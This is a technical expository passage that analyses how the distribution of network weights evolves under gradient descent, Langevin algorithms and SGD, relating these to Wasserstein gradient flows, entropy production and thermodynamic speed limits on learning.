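A JKO step searches over all distributions for the best one, whereas a training program holds a single weight vector and updates it using a gradient computed at that point. The distribution $\rho$ of weights across runs still moves at every step, because every run follows the same update rule. For full-batch gradient descent, the Langevin algorithm and plain SGD, one can write down exactly how $\rho$ moves and compare the result with a JKO step. The quadratic bowl is again the test case, with $\lambda=T=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and a Gaussian $\rho$ of mean 0 and variance 4.

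### Full-batch gradient descent

Gradient descent on the whole data set takes each run from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$. The new distribution is the old one with every bit of mass carried along by this map. Mathematicians call it the push-forward and write

$$\rho_{k+1}=(\mathrm{id}-\eta\nabla L)_{\#}\,\rho_k .$$

The first variation of the mean loss $\int L\rho\,d\theta$ is $L$, so the velocity field of its Wasserstein gradient is $\nabla L$. The formula is therefore an explicit Euler step for the mean loss. Wibisono (2018) adds, in *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures*, that if $\eta$ is below 1 divided by the largest curvature, the map is also the optimal transport from $\rho_k$ to $\rho_{k+1}$. With $\eta\lambda=1.5$ on the bowl, every run jumps across the minimum from $\theta$ to $-\theta/2$, whereas optimal transport of a symmetric cloud would move it to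 $\theta/2$. The loss still falls, but the runs travel further than $W_2(\rho_k,\rho_{k+1})$.

The step has no entropy term, so gradient descent from random initialisations follows the flow at $T=0$. On the bowl, each step multiplies the standard deviation by 0.9 and lowers the entropy by 0.105. The variance falls from 4 to 3.24 in the first step and eventually to zero. Wibisono notes that if the loss has several minima, the continuous version of this flow gives each minimum the probability that its basin had at the start. A Gibbs distribution would weight the minima by depth and curvature, regardless of the starting distribution.

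To include the entropy in the explicit step, each run would have to move to

$$\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)-\eta T\,\nabla\log\rho_k(\theta).$$

This is the explicit step that brings the variance on the bowl to 3.42. It requires the slope of $\log\rho_k$ at the run's position, which depends on where all the other runs are. Even if the starting density is known, only one such step is possible in general, because it gives new positions but no formula for the new density.

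### The Langevin algorithm

Noise provides a way round this. The Langevin algorithm does two things in each step, and each has its own effect on $\rho$:

$$\rho_{k+1/2}=(\mathrm{id}-\eta\nabla L)_{\#}\,\rho_k,\qquad \rho_{k+1}=\rho_{k+1/2}*\mathcal N(0,\,2\eta T I).$$

The gradient part is the explicit step for the mean loss. The star stands for convolution, which blurs the density with a Gaussian of variance $2\eta T$ in each direction. This blurring exactly solves the heat equation $\partial\rho/\partial t=T\Delta\rho$ over a time $\eta$, and the heat equation is the gradient flow of $-T$ times the entropy. The algorithm therefore takes an explicit (forward) step for the loss and then follows the entropy's flow exactly. Wibisono calls this combination forward-flow. Each run can carry out the entropy's exact flow by adding its own random numbers, with no information about the other runs.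 This reverses the usual situation in optimisation, where one can compute a gradient step but not the exact flow.

On the bowl the gradient step takes the variance from 4 to 3.24, and the noise adds 0.2, which makes 3.44. The exact flow gives 3.456, so the first step is very accurate. Repeating the step brings the variance to the solution of $V=(1-\eta\lambda)^2V+2\eta T$, which is

$$V=\frac{T}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\eta\lambda/2}.$$

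With these numbers it is $1/0.95\approx1.053$, while the Gibbs distribution has variance 1. However long the algorithm runs, the excess remains.

The bias comes from a mismatch between the two halves of the step. A finite step alone does not cause it, since JKO steps are also finite and have no such bias. Suppose that $T=1$ and the runs already follow the Gibbs distribution, with standard deviation 1. The gradient step shrinks this to 0.9, and the entropy part has to bring it back to exactly 1. Under the heat equation, a Gaussian's standard deviation $s$ grows at the speed $T/s$. That speed is 1.11 at $s=0.9$ and stays above 1 until $s$ reaches 1, so in a time of 0.1 the standard deviation grows by more than 0.1 and overshoots to about 1.005. An implicit step for the entropy would use the speed at the end point, $T/1=1$, and bring $s$ back to exactly 1.

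The same argument works for any smooth loss if the steps are small enough. An implicit entropy step takes a point $x$ to the point $y$ that solves $y=x-\eta T\nabla\log\rho_{k+1}(y)$. If $\rho_{k+1}$ is the Gibbs distribution $\pi$, then $-T\nabla\log\pi=\nabla L$, and the condition becomes $x=y-\eta\nabla L(y)$. The gradient step takes a run from $y$ to this same $x$, so the entropy step returns every run to its starting point, and the two steps together leave $\pi$ unchanged.

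Wibisono illustrates the mismatch with a deterministic example. The goal is to minimise $\frac12(x-1)^2+\frac12(x+1)^2$ by alternating between the two terms with step size $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, following the exact flow of each term in turn leads to about $-0.05$ instead of the minimiser, 0. Using an explicit step for the first term and the exact flow for the second leads to about $-0.025$. Of the nine ways to combine explicit, implicit and exact steps, only the two that pair an explicit step with an implicit one reach 0. So making one of the two steps more accurate does not by itself remove the bias.

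| Step on the bowl | Variance after one step from 4 | Variance in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact flow | 3.456 | 1 |
| JKO step | 3.485 | 1 |
| Explicit step for the whole free energy | 3.423 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | 3.240 | 0 |
| Langevin algorithm (forward-flow) | 3.440 | 1.053 |
| Explicit for the loss, implicit for the entropy | 3.437 | 1 |

The Langevin algorithm has the smallest error after one step of the approximations here, but it is one of only two that end at the wrong variance. For a bowl with $d$ equal directions and $\lambda=T=1$, the Wasserstein distance between its limit and the Gibbs distribution is about $\eta\sqrt d/4$. For other losses, Wibisono cites a bound on this distance that is also proportional to $\eta$. The bound holds if the curvature lies between two positive constants and does not change too abruptly.

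### Why the unbiased step is hard to carry out

The combination in the last row of the table is the forward-backward step. Its implicit half is a JKO step for the entropy alone, which has a closed-form solution when the density is Gaussian. If the loss is not quadratic, the gradient step turns the Gaussian into a non-Gaussian density, and that solution no longer applies.

Salim, Korba and Luise proved in *The Wasserstein Proximal Gradient Algorithm* (2020) that, if the loss is smooth and convex, forward-backward steps minimise the free energy at the same rates as the corresponding algorithm in ordinary space. Their theorem assumes that the implicit half of each step can be solved. *Linear convergence of proximal descent schemes on the Wasserstein space* (2024) mentions that some researchers now compute JKO steps with neural networks. Doing this for the weights of a large network would mean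 learning a distribution over millions of dimensions to take one step.

Other proposals change the step so that a single run can carry it out. One is to take an implicit step for the loss and then add noise, but this increases the bias on the quadratic bowl, where the variance settles at 1.152. Wibisono proposes a symmetrised Langevin algorithm, which takes an explicit loss step, adds noise of twice the usual variance, and then takes an implicit loss step. This algorithm has no bias on a quadratic bowl. In general some bias remains, and Wibisono leaves open whether it is of order $\eta^2$. Each step of the algorithm requires solving a small minimisation problem.

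The proximal sampler instead avoids the bias by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and then drawing the next position from $e^{-L/T}$ multiplied by a Gaussian around the noisy point. This leaves the Gibbs distribution exactly unchanged, and *Improved analysis for a proximal algorithm for sampling* (2022) shows that the procedure is a JKO scheme with an extra entropy term in the transport cost. But the draw is easy only when the Gaussian is narrow enough for the loss to look simple inside it.

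### Langevin steps with mini-batch gradients

The Langevin algorithm needs the full gradient at every step, which is expensive for a large data set. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced it with the mini-batch gradient $g_k$ and kept the added noise. In the notation used here, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta_k\,g_k+\sqrt{2\eta_kT}\;\xi_k .$$

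They wanted to sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the data. If $L$ is the average negative log-likelihood plus $1/N$ times the negative log-prior, the posterior is the Gibbs distribution at $T=1/N$.

Each step now contains both the added noise, with variance $2\eta T$ in every direction, and the batch noise, with covariance $\eta^2C/B$. Halving the step size halves the variance of the added noise but quarters the covariance of the batch noise, so the added noise dominates when the steps are small enough. Welling and Teh therefore let the step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. They argue informally that the runs then sample from the posterior. The algorithm behaves like SGD early on and like Langevin dynamics later.

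To tell when the change happens, they compare the two variances. In the present notation their criterion is

$$\frac{\eta\,\lambda_{\max}(C)}{2BT}\ll1,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(C)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $C$. Suppose that there are 50,000 examples, $B=128$ and $\lambda_{\max}(C)=1$. At $\eta=0.1$ the ratio is about 20, so the batch noise is far stronger than the noise the posterior requires. To bring the ratio down to 0.1, the step size must fall to about 0.0005. In a test with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks, Welling and Teh recovered the posterior very accurately, but they used 10,000 passes through the data to do so.

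### The exact law of plain SGD

Plain SGD adds no noise of its own. Once the batch $b$ is fixed, a step is ordinary gradient descent on the loss $L_b$ of that batch, and it pushes $\rho$ forward in the way described above. Different runs draw different batches, so the new distribution is the average of all these push-forwards:

$$\rho_{k+1}=\mathbb E_b\!\left[(\mathrm{id}-\eta\nabla L_b)_{\#}\,\rho_k\right].$$

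*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) starts from an equivalent equation and describes SGD as deterministic motion in a fluctuating landscape. The equation is exact for any step size, as long as each batch is drawn independently.

In the toy problem with examples at $-1$ and $+1$ and $B=1$, at each step half of the runs move from $\theta$ to $0.9\,\theta-0.1$ and the other half to $0.9\,\theta+0.1$. Each map contracts the distribution of runs, and only the offset between the two contracted copies keeps the variance from falling to zero. The variance obeys $V'=0.81V+0.01$ and settles at 0.0526. The Langevin algorithm with $T=0.05$ has the same recursion, so the two algorithms have the same mean and variance at every step.

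The SGD and Gibbs distributions differ in shape, though. SGD runs that start between $-1$ and 1 never leave that interval, while the Gibbs distribution puts a probability of about eight in a million outside it. If all runs start at the same point, $\rho_k$ consists of at most $2^k$ points and has infinite free energy. The difference is greater when the step size is large. With $\eta=2/3$ the maps are $\theta/3\pm2/3$, and $\rho$ converges to the uniform distribution on the Cantor set, which has no density. The entropy then falls by at least $\log(3/2)$ at every step, although the variance stays positive. The exact law has no term that favors high entropy, and such a term can only appear as an approximation when the steps are small.

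### The stochastic modified equation

To obtain that approximation, follow the average of a smooth test function $\varphi$ through one step. Taylor's theorem gives

$$\int\varphi\,\rho_{k+1}\,d\theta=\int\Big(\varphi-\eta\nabla L\cdot\nabla\varphi+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[g^{\top}\nabla^2\varphi\;g\big]\Big)\rho_k\,d\theta+O(\eta^3).$$

Only the mean and the second moments of the batch gradient appear up to this order, and the second moments are $\mathbb E[gg^\top]=C/B+\nabla L\nabla L^\top$. A continuous random process will therefore mimic SGD if its mean displacement and covariance over a time $\eta$ are nearly the same. The mean displacement should be $-\eta\nabla L$ and the covariance $\eta^2C/B$. The equation from the start of the report meets both requirements, and $C$ may now vary from place to place:

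$$d\theta=-\nabla L\,dt+\sqrt{\eta/B}\;C(\theta)^{1/2}\,dW .$$

Li, Tai and E (2015) named it a stochastic modified equation in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*. The name is by analogy with the method of modified equations, which is used to analyse the finite difference schemes that solve differential equations on computers.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018), gives a rigorous theorem under weaker conditions. Fix a time horizon $t_{\max}$ and a smooth test function $\varphi$ that grows no faster than a polynomial. If $\Theta$ solves the equation, then

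$$\max_{k\eta\le t_{\max}}\big|\mathbb E\,\varphi(\theta_k)-\mathbb E\,\varphi(\Theta_{k\eta})\big|\le K\eta ,$$

with a constant $K$ that does not depend on $\eta$. The mean displacements in one step differ by an amount of order $\eta^2$, and the horizon contains about $t_{\max}/\eta$ steps, so the errors add up to order $\eta$. The main assumption is that the gradient for each example changes at a bounded rate as the weights move.

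This closeness is called weak because it concerns distributions, not individual paths, so a weak approximation can replace coin flips with Gaussian noise. The constant $K$ depends on the test function, the horizon and the number of weights, and Li and colleagues do not estimate it tightly. With $\eta=0.1$, a hundred thousand steps correspond to $t=10{,}000$, and the theorem gives no usable bound over so long a time. It also does not cover rare events, such as a run leaving a deep basin, because their probability can be far smaller than an error of order $\eta$.

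Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, stresses that the gradient flow $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L$, which has no noise, has the same order of accuracy as the equation with covariance $C$. So does the equation with almost any other smooth covariance. Because the noise has an effect of order $\eta$, a theorem of order $\eta$ is not enough to identify the correct covariance. The correct covariance is necessary only for accuracy of order $\eta^2$, which also requires a correction to the loss.

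The noise term can still make the error much smaller. When the toy problem starts at its minimum, the true mean squared weight after a long time is 0.0526. The gradient flow predicts 0 and the stochastic equation predicts 0.05, so the noise term reduces the error by a factor of twenty. Perko compared the errors systematically for linear regression and found that the stochastic equations are usually better than gradient flow when the data contain residual noise. Which of them is best depends on the batch size and on how heavy-tailed the input features are.

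Simulations by Li and colleagues support the equation in small cases. For the loss $\theta^2$, with two examples that pull towards $-1$ and $+1$, they averaged 5,000 runs from $\theta=1$ with $\eta=0.005$. A version of the equation with the correction to the loss predicted that the runs would descend for about 264 steps and then mostly fluctuate. The simulated means, variances and turning point agreed with this version. The agreement was also good for a bumpy loss with two weights, at $\eta=0.0001$.

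### From SGD to the flow of Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto

The density of the stochastic modified equation obeys a Fokker–Planck equation, which Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) study in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla L)+\frac{\eta}{2B}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}\big(C_{ij}\,\rho\big).$$

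Written as a continuity equation, it has the velocity

$$v=-\nabla L-\frac{\eta}{2B}\left(\nabla\cdot C+C\,\nabla\log\rho\right),$$

where the vector $\nabla\cdot C$ has the components $\sum_j\partial C_{ij}/\partial\theta_j$. If $C=\sigma^2I$ with the same $\sigma^2$ everywhere, $\nabla\cdot C$ vanishes and $v$ reduces to the velocity of the Wasserstein gradient flow, $-\nabla(L+T\log\rho)$, with the familiar temperature $T=\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$.

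For SGD to follow this flow, its steps must be small compared with the scale on which the gradient changes. Near a minimum, this means $\eta\lambda\ll1$ for every curvature $\lambda$. (A later section covers errors of order $\eta^2$ per step.) The accumulated noise must also be nearly Gaussian. The noise in a single step need not be Gaussian, because the sum of many small independent errors with finite variance approaches a Gaussian while the weights move only a little. Very heavy-tailed gradients can prevent this convergence.

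The batches must also be independent. Most programs shuffle the data and use every example once before repeating any, which makes the batches depend on one another. Perko points out that the existing theory does not cover such training over several passes, and proposes a replacement in which the same Brownian path returns in every pass, possibly rearranged. This replacement still lacks a rigorous approximation theorem. A single pass over fresh data does give independent batches, but $L$ is then the expected loss on new data rather than the training loss.

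The noise covariance must be the same at every $\theta$. Suppose the noise is isotropic but its variance $\sigma^2(\theta)$ varies over a bounded region where the loss is flat. The density of runs $\rho$ then stops changing when $\sigma^2\rho$ is constant, so it is twice as high where the variance is half as large, whereas the Gibbs distribution for a flat loss would be uniform.

Finally, the noise must be isotropic, which is impossible for most modern networks. Barbieri and colleagues note that the rank of $C$ is at most $N-1$, because the deviations of the $N$ example gradients from their mean add up to zero. A network with more weights than training examples therefore has directions with no batch noise.

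Even if all these conditions hold, SGD has a different limit from the one in the 1998 theorem. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto keep $T$ fixed as the steps shrink, and the Langevin algorithm can do the same. In SGD the batch contains at least one example, so $T$ is at most $\eta\sigma^2/2$ and goes to zero with $\eta$, which leaves gradient flow without entropy. The flow at a positive temperature can only approximate SGD at a small but finite step size. On the bowl the approximation is good, because the relative error of the predicted variance is about $\eta\lambda/2$.

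Moving from $\eta=0.1$ and $B=32$ to $\eta=0.8$ and $B=256$ leaves the temperature $T$ unchanged, so the approximation predicts the same $\rho$ at a given time $t$. Training reaches that time in an eighth of the steps, using the same number of examples. The prediction fails once the step is too large for the curvature. In a direction with curvature 5, for example, gradient descent is stable at $\eta=0.1$ but diverges at $\eta=0.8$.

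Reducing the learning rate during training lowers the temperature of the runs. For a single weight with a quadratic loss and constant noise, Li and colleagues derived the schedule that minimizes the expected final loss. It keeps the learning rate at its maximum until time $t^*$, when fluctuations begin to dominate, then decays it as $1/(1+\lambda(t-t^*))$.

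## What does the flow predict about entropy production?

When training does follow the ideal flow, the free energy of $\rho$ falls, and its rate of fall depends only on how fast probability moves. In Otto's geometry, a move with velocity field $v$ changes $F$ at the rate $\int\nabla(L+T\log\rho)\cdot v\,\rho\,d\theta$. The Langevin velocity is $v=-\nabla(L+T\log\rho)$, so

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=-\int\|v\|^2\rho\;d\theta .$$

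This is the dissipation identity, which Okanohara derives in full for densities that are positive everywhere and decay fast enough at infinity. The identity also requires a fixed loss and a fixed temperature. If a learning-rate schedule lowers $T$, the rate gains an extra term $-H(\rho)\,dT/dt$, even if no probability moves.

The integral has two other useful forms. Since $L+T\log\rho$ equals $T\log(\rho/\pi)$ plus a constant, the velocity is $v=-T\,\nabla\log(\rho/\pi)$, and

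$$\int\|v\|^2\rho\;d\theta=T^2\int\Big\|\nabla\log\frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big\|^2\rho\;d\theta .$$

The integral on the right is the relative Fisher information. It is large when the ratio of $\rho$ to the Gibbs distribution varies steeply where there are many runs.

The other form comes from thermodynamics. Aurell, Gawędzki and colleagues (2012), in *Refined Second Law of Thermodynamics for fast random processes*, define the entropy production of a Langevin process as the change in its own entropy plus the heat it releases divided by $T$. In a fixed loss landscape the heat is simply the fall in mean loss. Entropy production up to time $t$ is therefore

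$$H(\rho_t)-H(\rho_0)+\frac1T\left(\int L\,\rho_0\,d\theta-\int L\,\rho_t\,d\theta\right)=\frac{F(\rho_0)-F(\rho_t)}{T},$$

and its rate is the mean squared velocity divided by $T$. Free energy is $T$ times the relative entropy to $\pi$, plus a constant, so entropy production also equals the fall in relative entropy. However long the runs continue, they can never produce more than $D(\rho_0\,\|\,\pi)$ in total.

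For example, suppose a single weight has loss $\theta^2/2$ at $T=1$, and the runs start from a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The Gibbs distribution also has variance 1, so the variance stays constant while the mean decays as $2e^{-t}$. All the imagined points move at the same velocity, $-2e^{-t}$. The squared velocity adds up to $2(1-e^{-2t})$ by time $t$, which is 1.729 at $t=1$. The definition gives the same number, because the entropy stays constant while the mean loss falls from 2.5 to 0.771.

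### Irreversibility, but not heat from the chip

Entropy production measures how easily one can tell the direction of time. Suppose a recording of the weights shows either a run from $\rho_0$ played forwards or a run from $\rho_t$ played backwards. A viewer who knows the loss and the temperature can calculate the odds that the run is playing forwards. Entropy production is the average logarithm of these odds over recordings that do play forwards. *Thermodynamic interpretation of Wasserstein distance* (Dechant and Sakurai, 2019) uses this comparison of forward and reversed paths as a definition. In the example, an entropy production of 1.729 corresponds to odds of about 5.6 to 1. With a thousand such independent weights it would be 1,729, and the viewer would almost never be wrong. Once the runs follow the Gibbs distribution, forward and backward recordings look the same and entropy production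 stops.

The "heat" in the formula is a fall in the loss, and it has no fixed relation to the electricity a computer uses. Running the same training program on a chip that needs twice the power doesn't change $\rho$ or its entropy production. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters on current hardware takes about 0.1 joules per token (a word or part of a word). Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing a bit, would allow conventional digital hardware to use about $10^{-8}$ joules per token, and neither figure involves the entropy production of $\rho$.

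The two can coincide in a machine whose variables are physical coordinates in contact with a warm environment. Tkachenko considers a network whose neuron values are such coordinates, and simulates a small one that classifies handwritten digits. The work needed to switch from one input to the next is at least the squared Wasserstein distance between the two states of the neurons, divided by the product of the switching time and a mobility constant. When the switching was slow, the simulated work came within four percent of this minimum.

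### The speed limit

Tkachenko's minimum is an instance of a general speed limit, which follows from the dissipation identity and the formula of Benamou and Brenier. By that formula, any flow that carries $\rho_0$ to $\rho_t$ in a time $t$ has a total squared velocity of at least $W_2^2/t$. The Langevin flow is one such flow, so

$$F(\rho_0)-F(\rho_t)=\int_0^t\!\!\int\|v\|^2\rho\;d\theta\,ds\;\ge\;\frac{W_2(\rho_0,\rho_t)^2}{t}.$$

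The double integral is the dissipation, and dividing it by $T$ gives the entropy production. Equality holds only if $\rho$ follows a geodesic (a shortest path in Wasserstein space) at constant speed.

Physicists found this bound while asking how little heat a small system can release when it changes state quickly. The ordinary second law only requires entropy production to be non-negative, and a process can approach zero only by going infinitely slowly. Aurell and colleagues credit *Optimal protocols and optimal transport in stochastic thermodynamics* (2010) with first connecting the minimum for a fixed duration to optimal transport. Their 2012 theorem also shows that an experimenter can reach the minimum by varying the potential, which plays the role of the loss, over time. They calculated the best way to vary it for a model of a micron-sized particle in an optical trap whose two wells merge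 into one, erasing about one bit.

Dechant and Sakurai identified the minimum entropy production with $W_2^2$ divided by the product of mobility, temperature and time. Physicists could then use known estimates of the Wasserstein distance. One estimate puts only the means and covariance matrices of the two distributions into the formula for the distance between Gaussians, and the result never exceeds the true $W_2$, whatever the shapes of the distributions. Training with momentum resembles the motion of particles with inertia. Dechant and Sakurai showed that the bound on entropy production also holds for such particles if $W_2$ compares only their positions, although in general no choice of forces attains it.

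### A steepest-descent curve is not a geodesic

Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto's theorem makes it tempting to think that the Langevin flow takes the cheapest route from its start to its end. It doesn't, because it follows the local slope of the free energy and has no set destination. The example with mean 2 shows how far the dissipation can exceed the bound:

| Time $t$ | Dissipation up to $t$ | Bound $W_2^2/t$ |
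|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3625 | 0.3622 |
| 1 | 1.729 | 1.598 |
| 3 | 1.995 | 1.204 |
| 10 | 2.000 | 0.400 |

In this example the route is the shortest possible, because the Gaussian slides along a line without changing shape. The whole gap comes from its uneven speed, since it starts fast and slows as it approaches the minimum. By $t=10$ it has been almost at rest for most of the time, while the flow that produces the least entropy would have moved slowly over the full ten units.

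To reach the bound at $t=1$, the Gaussian would have to travel at a constant speed of 1.264. It can do this if the loss moves. If the bowl keeps its shape while its centre slides from 0.736 to $-0.528$, staying 1.264 ahead of the mean, the runs reach the same final distribution with a dissipation of 1.598. But moving the bowl takes work, so the fall in free energy no longer equals the dissipation.

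With two weights, the route usually bends as well. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 4, $T=1$, and the runs start with the Gibbs covariance but mean $(2,2)$. The mean's second coordinate decays four times as fast as its first, so the mean drops steeply and then moves slowly along the first axis. By $t=1$ the dissipation is 9.73 and the bound is 5.45.

Nakazato and Ito (2021), in *Geometrical aspects of entropy production in stochastic thermodynamics based on Wasserstein distance*, separate the two causes of such gaps. They show that if $\ell$ is the length of the path that $\rho$ actually takes, then

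$$\text{dissipation}\;\ge\;\frac{\ell^2}{t}\;\ge\;\frac{W_2(\rho_0,\rho_t)^2}{t}.$$

In the example with two weights, the middle term is 6.06, so uneven speed accounts for most of the gap and the bend in the path accounts for the remaining 0.61.

The same bound can be used to estimate dissipation from snapshots, by applying it to each interval between consecutive snapshots and adding the results. In the one-weight example, a single interval from 0 to 3 gives 1.204, three intervals of length 1 give 1.844, and six of length 0.5 give 1.954. The sum converges to the true value of 1.995 as the intervals shrink. The estimate uses only the distribution at each snapshot, so individual runs don't have to be followed from one snapshot to the next.

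### Okanohara's speed limit for learning

*Speed-accuracy relations for diffusion models* (2024), which Okanohara co-wrote, brought the same bound into machine learning. In January 2026, Okanohara applied it to the distribution of the weights and named it the Epistemic Speed Limit. The 2026 paper defines entropy production as the mean squared velocity, without the factor $1/T$. The previous paragraphs call this quantity dissipation, and a footnote in the paper distinguishes it from thermodynamic entropy production. The difference matters most at low temperature. In full-batch gradient flow, where $T=0$, dissipation is the fall in mean loss, while thermodynamic entropy production is infinite because the noiseless motion never runs backwards.

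Combined with the definition of free energy, the speed limit becomes a statement about the loss. If the runs follow the ideal flow for a time $t$, then

$$\int L\,\rho_0\,d\theta-\int L\,\rho_t\,d\theta\;\ge\;\frac{W_2(\rho_0,\rho_t)^2}{t}+T\,\big(H(\rho_0)-H(\rho_t)\big).$$

The mean loss has to fall by at least the amount needed for the transport plus the amount needed for any narrowing of the distribution. Solving for $t$, as *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) does for the physical version, gives the minimum time for a given transformation at a given dissipation.

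Okanohara describes the bound as independent of the learning algorithm. This is true of the inequality between squared velocity and $W_2$, which holds for any density that a velocity field carries. But if an algorithm does not follow the gradient flow, the squared velocity need not equal the fall in free energy, and the inequality gives only the minimum squared velocity, integrated over time, needed to move between two densities in a given time. It constrains the loss only when combined with the dissipation identity, and so only under the conditions for the ideal flow.

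The paper also uses the bound to interpret training methods. It suggests that curriculum learning, which presents easy examples first, and distillation, in which one network learns from another, work by guiding $\rho$ along more direct paths. It also suggests that excess dissipation shows up as unstable or poorly reproducible training. These hypotheses don't follow from the theorem, and the paper contains no experiments. Okanohara acknowledges that a path with more dissipation can lead to a network that generalises better.

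The same caution applies to the suggestion that the bound rules out arbitrarily explosive growth of intelligence. The bound implies a minimum time only if dissipation is capped, and in a fixed landscape the cap is the available free energy. Multiplying the loss and the temperature by ten raises that cap tenfold and makes the flow ten times as fast. Also, $t$ is the step size times the number of steps, so a minimum $t$ limits neither the hours of training nor the number of steps a faster computer can take in an hour.

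### What if $W_2$ is unknown?

Applying the speed limit to a real network requires the Wasserstein distance between two distributions over millions of weights. Estimating it directly from a few hundred runs gives badly wrong results. For example, two independent samples of 100 points from the same Gaussian, with variance 1 in each of a million dimensions, are about 1,414 apart in Wasserstein distance, because almost every pair of points is about that far apart. The true distance between the distributions is zero.

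Bounds on $W_2$ are easier to obtain. Nakazato and Ito show that the squared distances between the marginal distributions of two parts of a system add up to no more than the total $W_2^2$. The same reasoning applies when each weight is treated as a separate part, because squared displacement is a sum over coordinates. Each weight's contribution is found by sorting its values across runs at the two times, pairing them in order, and averaging the squared differences. The sum of these contributions is a lower bound on $W_2^2$, though the sampling errors, which are small for a single weight, also add up. The bound misses changes that affect only the correlations between weights.

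$W_2^2$ also has a simple upper bound. It cannot exceed the mean squared distance between each run's start and end points, because pairing those points is one possible transport plan. Suppose that a classifier's loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1 over 10,000 steps at $\eta=0.1$, so that $t=1{,}000$, and that a typical run ends at a distance of 10 from its start. The minimum dissipation set by the speed limit is then at most $100/1{,}000=0.1$. If the temperature is low enough for the entropy term to be negligible, the actual dissipation is 2.2, so the bound holds but is less than a twentieth of the actual dissipation.

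At such low temperatures it also reduces to something more elementary. Under gradient flow without noise, every single run satisfies

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|^2\le t\,\big(L(\theta_0)-L(\theta_t)\big),$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, no run could end more than 47 from its start. One can check this on a single run, with no distributions or entropy involved.

Distance in weight space is also a poor guide to what a network has learned. A rectified linear unit passes positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If we multiply such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function, but its weights may have moved a long way.

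A short distance does not guarantee that training can cover it. In *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II*, Okanohara (2026) gives an example with two weights where the available updates can change only the first. The targets $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally far from the origin, but only $(1,0)$ is reachable. In the September 2026 revision, Okanohara treats the transport bound as a necessary condition and withdraws earlier claims that a single measure of capacity determines whether a network can learn new tasks.

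The bound is uninformative for a stationary distribution, because $W_2$ is then zero even though probability currents can keep producing entropy, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes for SGD. The bound also relies on continuous motion. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that with finite steps and finite data, the reverse of an SGD step often has probability zero, so the usual entropy production diverges.

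### A speed limit on information

A different kind of speed limit avoids $W_2$ altogether. Kobayashi and Dechant (2026), in *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics*, ask how quickly the weights can gain information about the source of the data. Let $z$ be a number that characterises the source, such as the slope of a line from which noisy data points come. The distribution of the weights after $k$ steps then depends on $z$, and its Fisher information about $z$ is

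$$J_k=\int\left(\frac{\partial\log\rho_k}{\partial z}\right)^{2}\rho_k\;d\theta .$$

The Fisher information $J_k$ involves the derivative with respect to $z$, whereas the relative Fisher information in the dissipation identity involves derivatives with respect to the weights. The larger $J_k$ is, the more precisely one could infer $z$ from the weights, since no unbiased estimate of $z$ can have a variance below $1/J_k$.

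Kobayashi and Dechant treat the error of the batch gradient as Gaussian with covariance $M=C/B$, and obtain

$$J_{k+1}-J_k\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[(\partial_z\nabla L)^{\top}M^{-1}(\partial_z\nabla L)\Big]+\frac12\,\mathbb E\,\big\|M^{-1/2}(\partial_zM)M^{-1/2}\big\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The first term, the drift budget, is large when the average gradient depends strongly on $z$ in directions with little noise. The second, the noise budget, reflects what the covariance of the noise itself reveals about $z$. The proof is short. The weights before and after a step jointly contain $J_k$ plus the information that the step adds, and the right-hand side is the most the step can add. The new weights alone cannot contain more than both together.

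They checked the bound on linear regression with a single weight. The data follow $y=\alpha x$ plus noise of standard deviation 0.5, where $x$ has variance 1 and the slope $\alpha$ is 1. The batch size is 100 and the step size is 0.01. The weight's information gain peaks at about 400 per step, which matches the drift budget and equals the Fisher information about the slope in 100 fresh examples. At that point, SGD extracts all the information about the slope in each batch. Later the gain falls to zero and $J_k$ levels off at about 80,000, the information in 200 batches, because with a constant step size, noise erases old information as fast as new batches add it.

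The timing agrees less clearly. Kobayashi and Dechant report that the gain peaks at $t=4.040$, or about step 404, while the bound predicts 4.033 from the time at which the drift budget settles. The predicted time is half the logarithm of the ratio of the weight's initial mean squared distance from $\alpha$ to its final variance. A value of 4.03 requires an initial squared distance of about 0.04, which is the variance of the starting weights. But the starting weights are centred on 0, one unit away from $\alpha$, so the squared distance is 1.04 and the formula gives about 5.66. The supplement states the assumption that the initial squared distance and the initial variance are nearly equal. The close match in time therefore applies only to runs whose starting weights are close to $\alpha$ on average, while the predicted height of the peak doesn't depend on this assumption.

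The comparison also relies on the stochastic modified equation for an infinite data set. Separately, Kobayashi and Dechant simulated 5,000 SGD runs for each of several finite data sets and found that the accumulated information approached the equation's prediction as the data sets grew.

In a second test, the model approximated a sine wave with twelve bell-shaped functions and a constant. The weights gained information about the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase on different time scales. Directions of high curvature in weight space peaked first, and each direction nearly reached its own bound. The bound on the total was looser because the directions peaked at different times.

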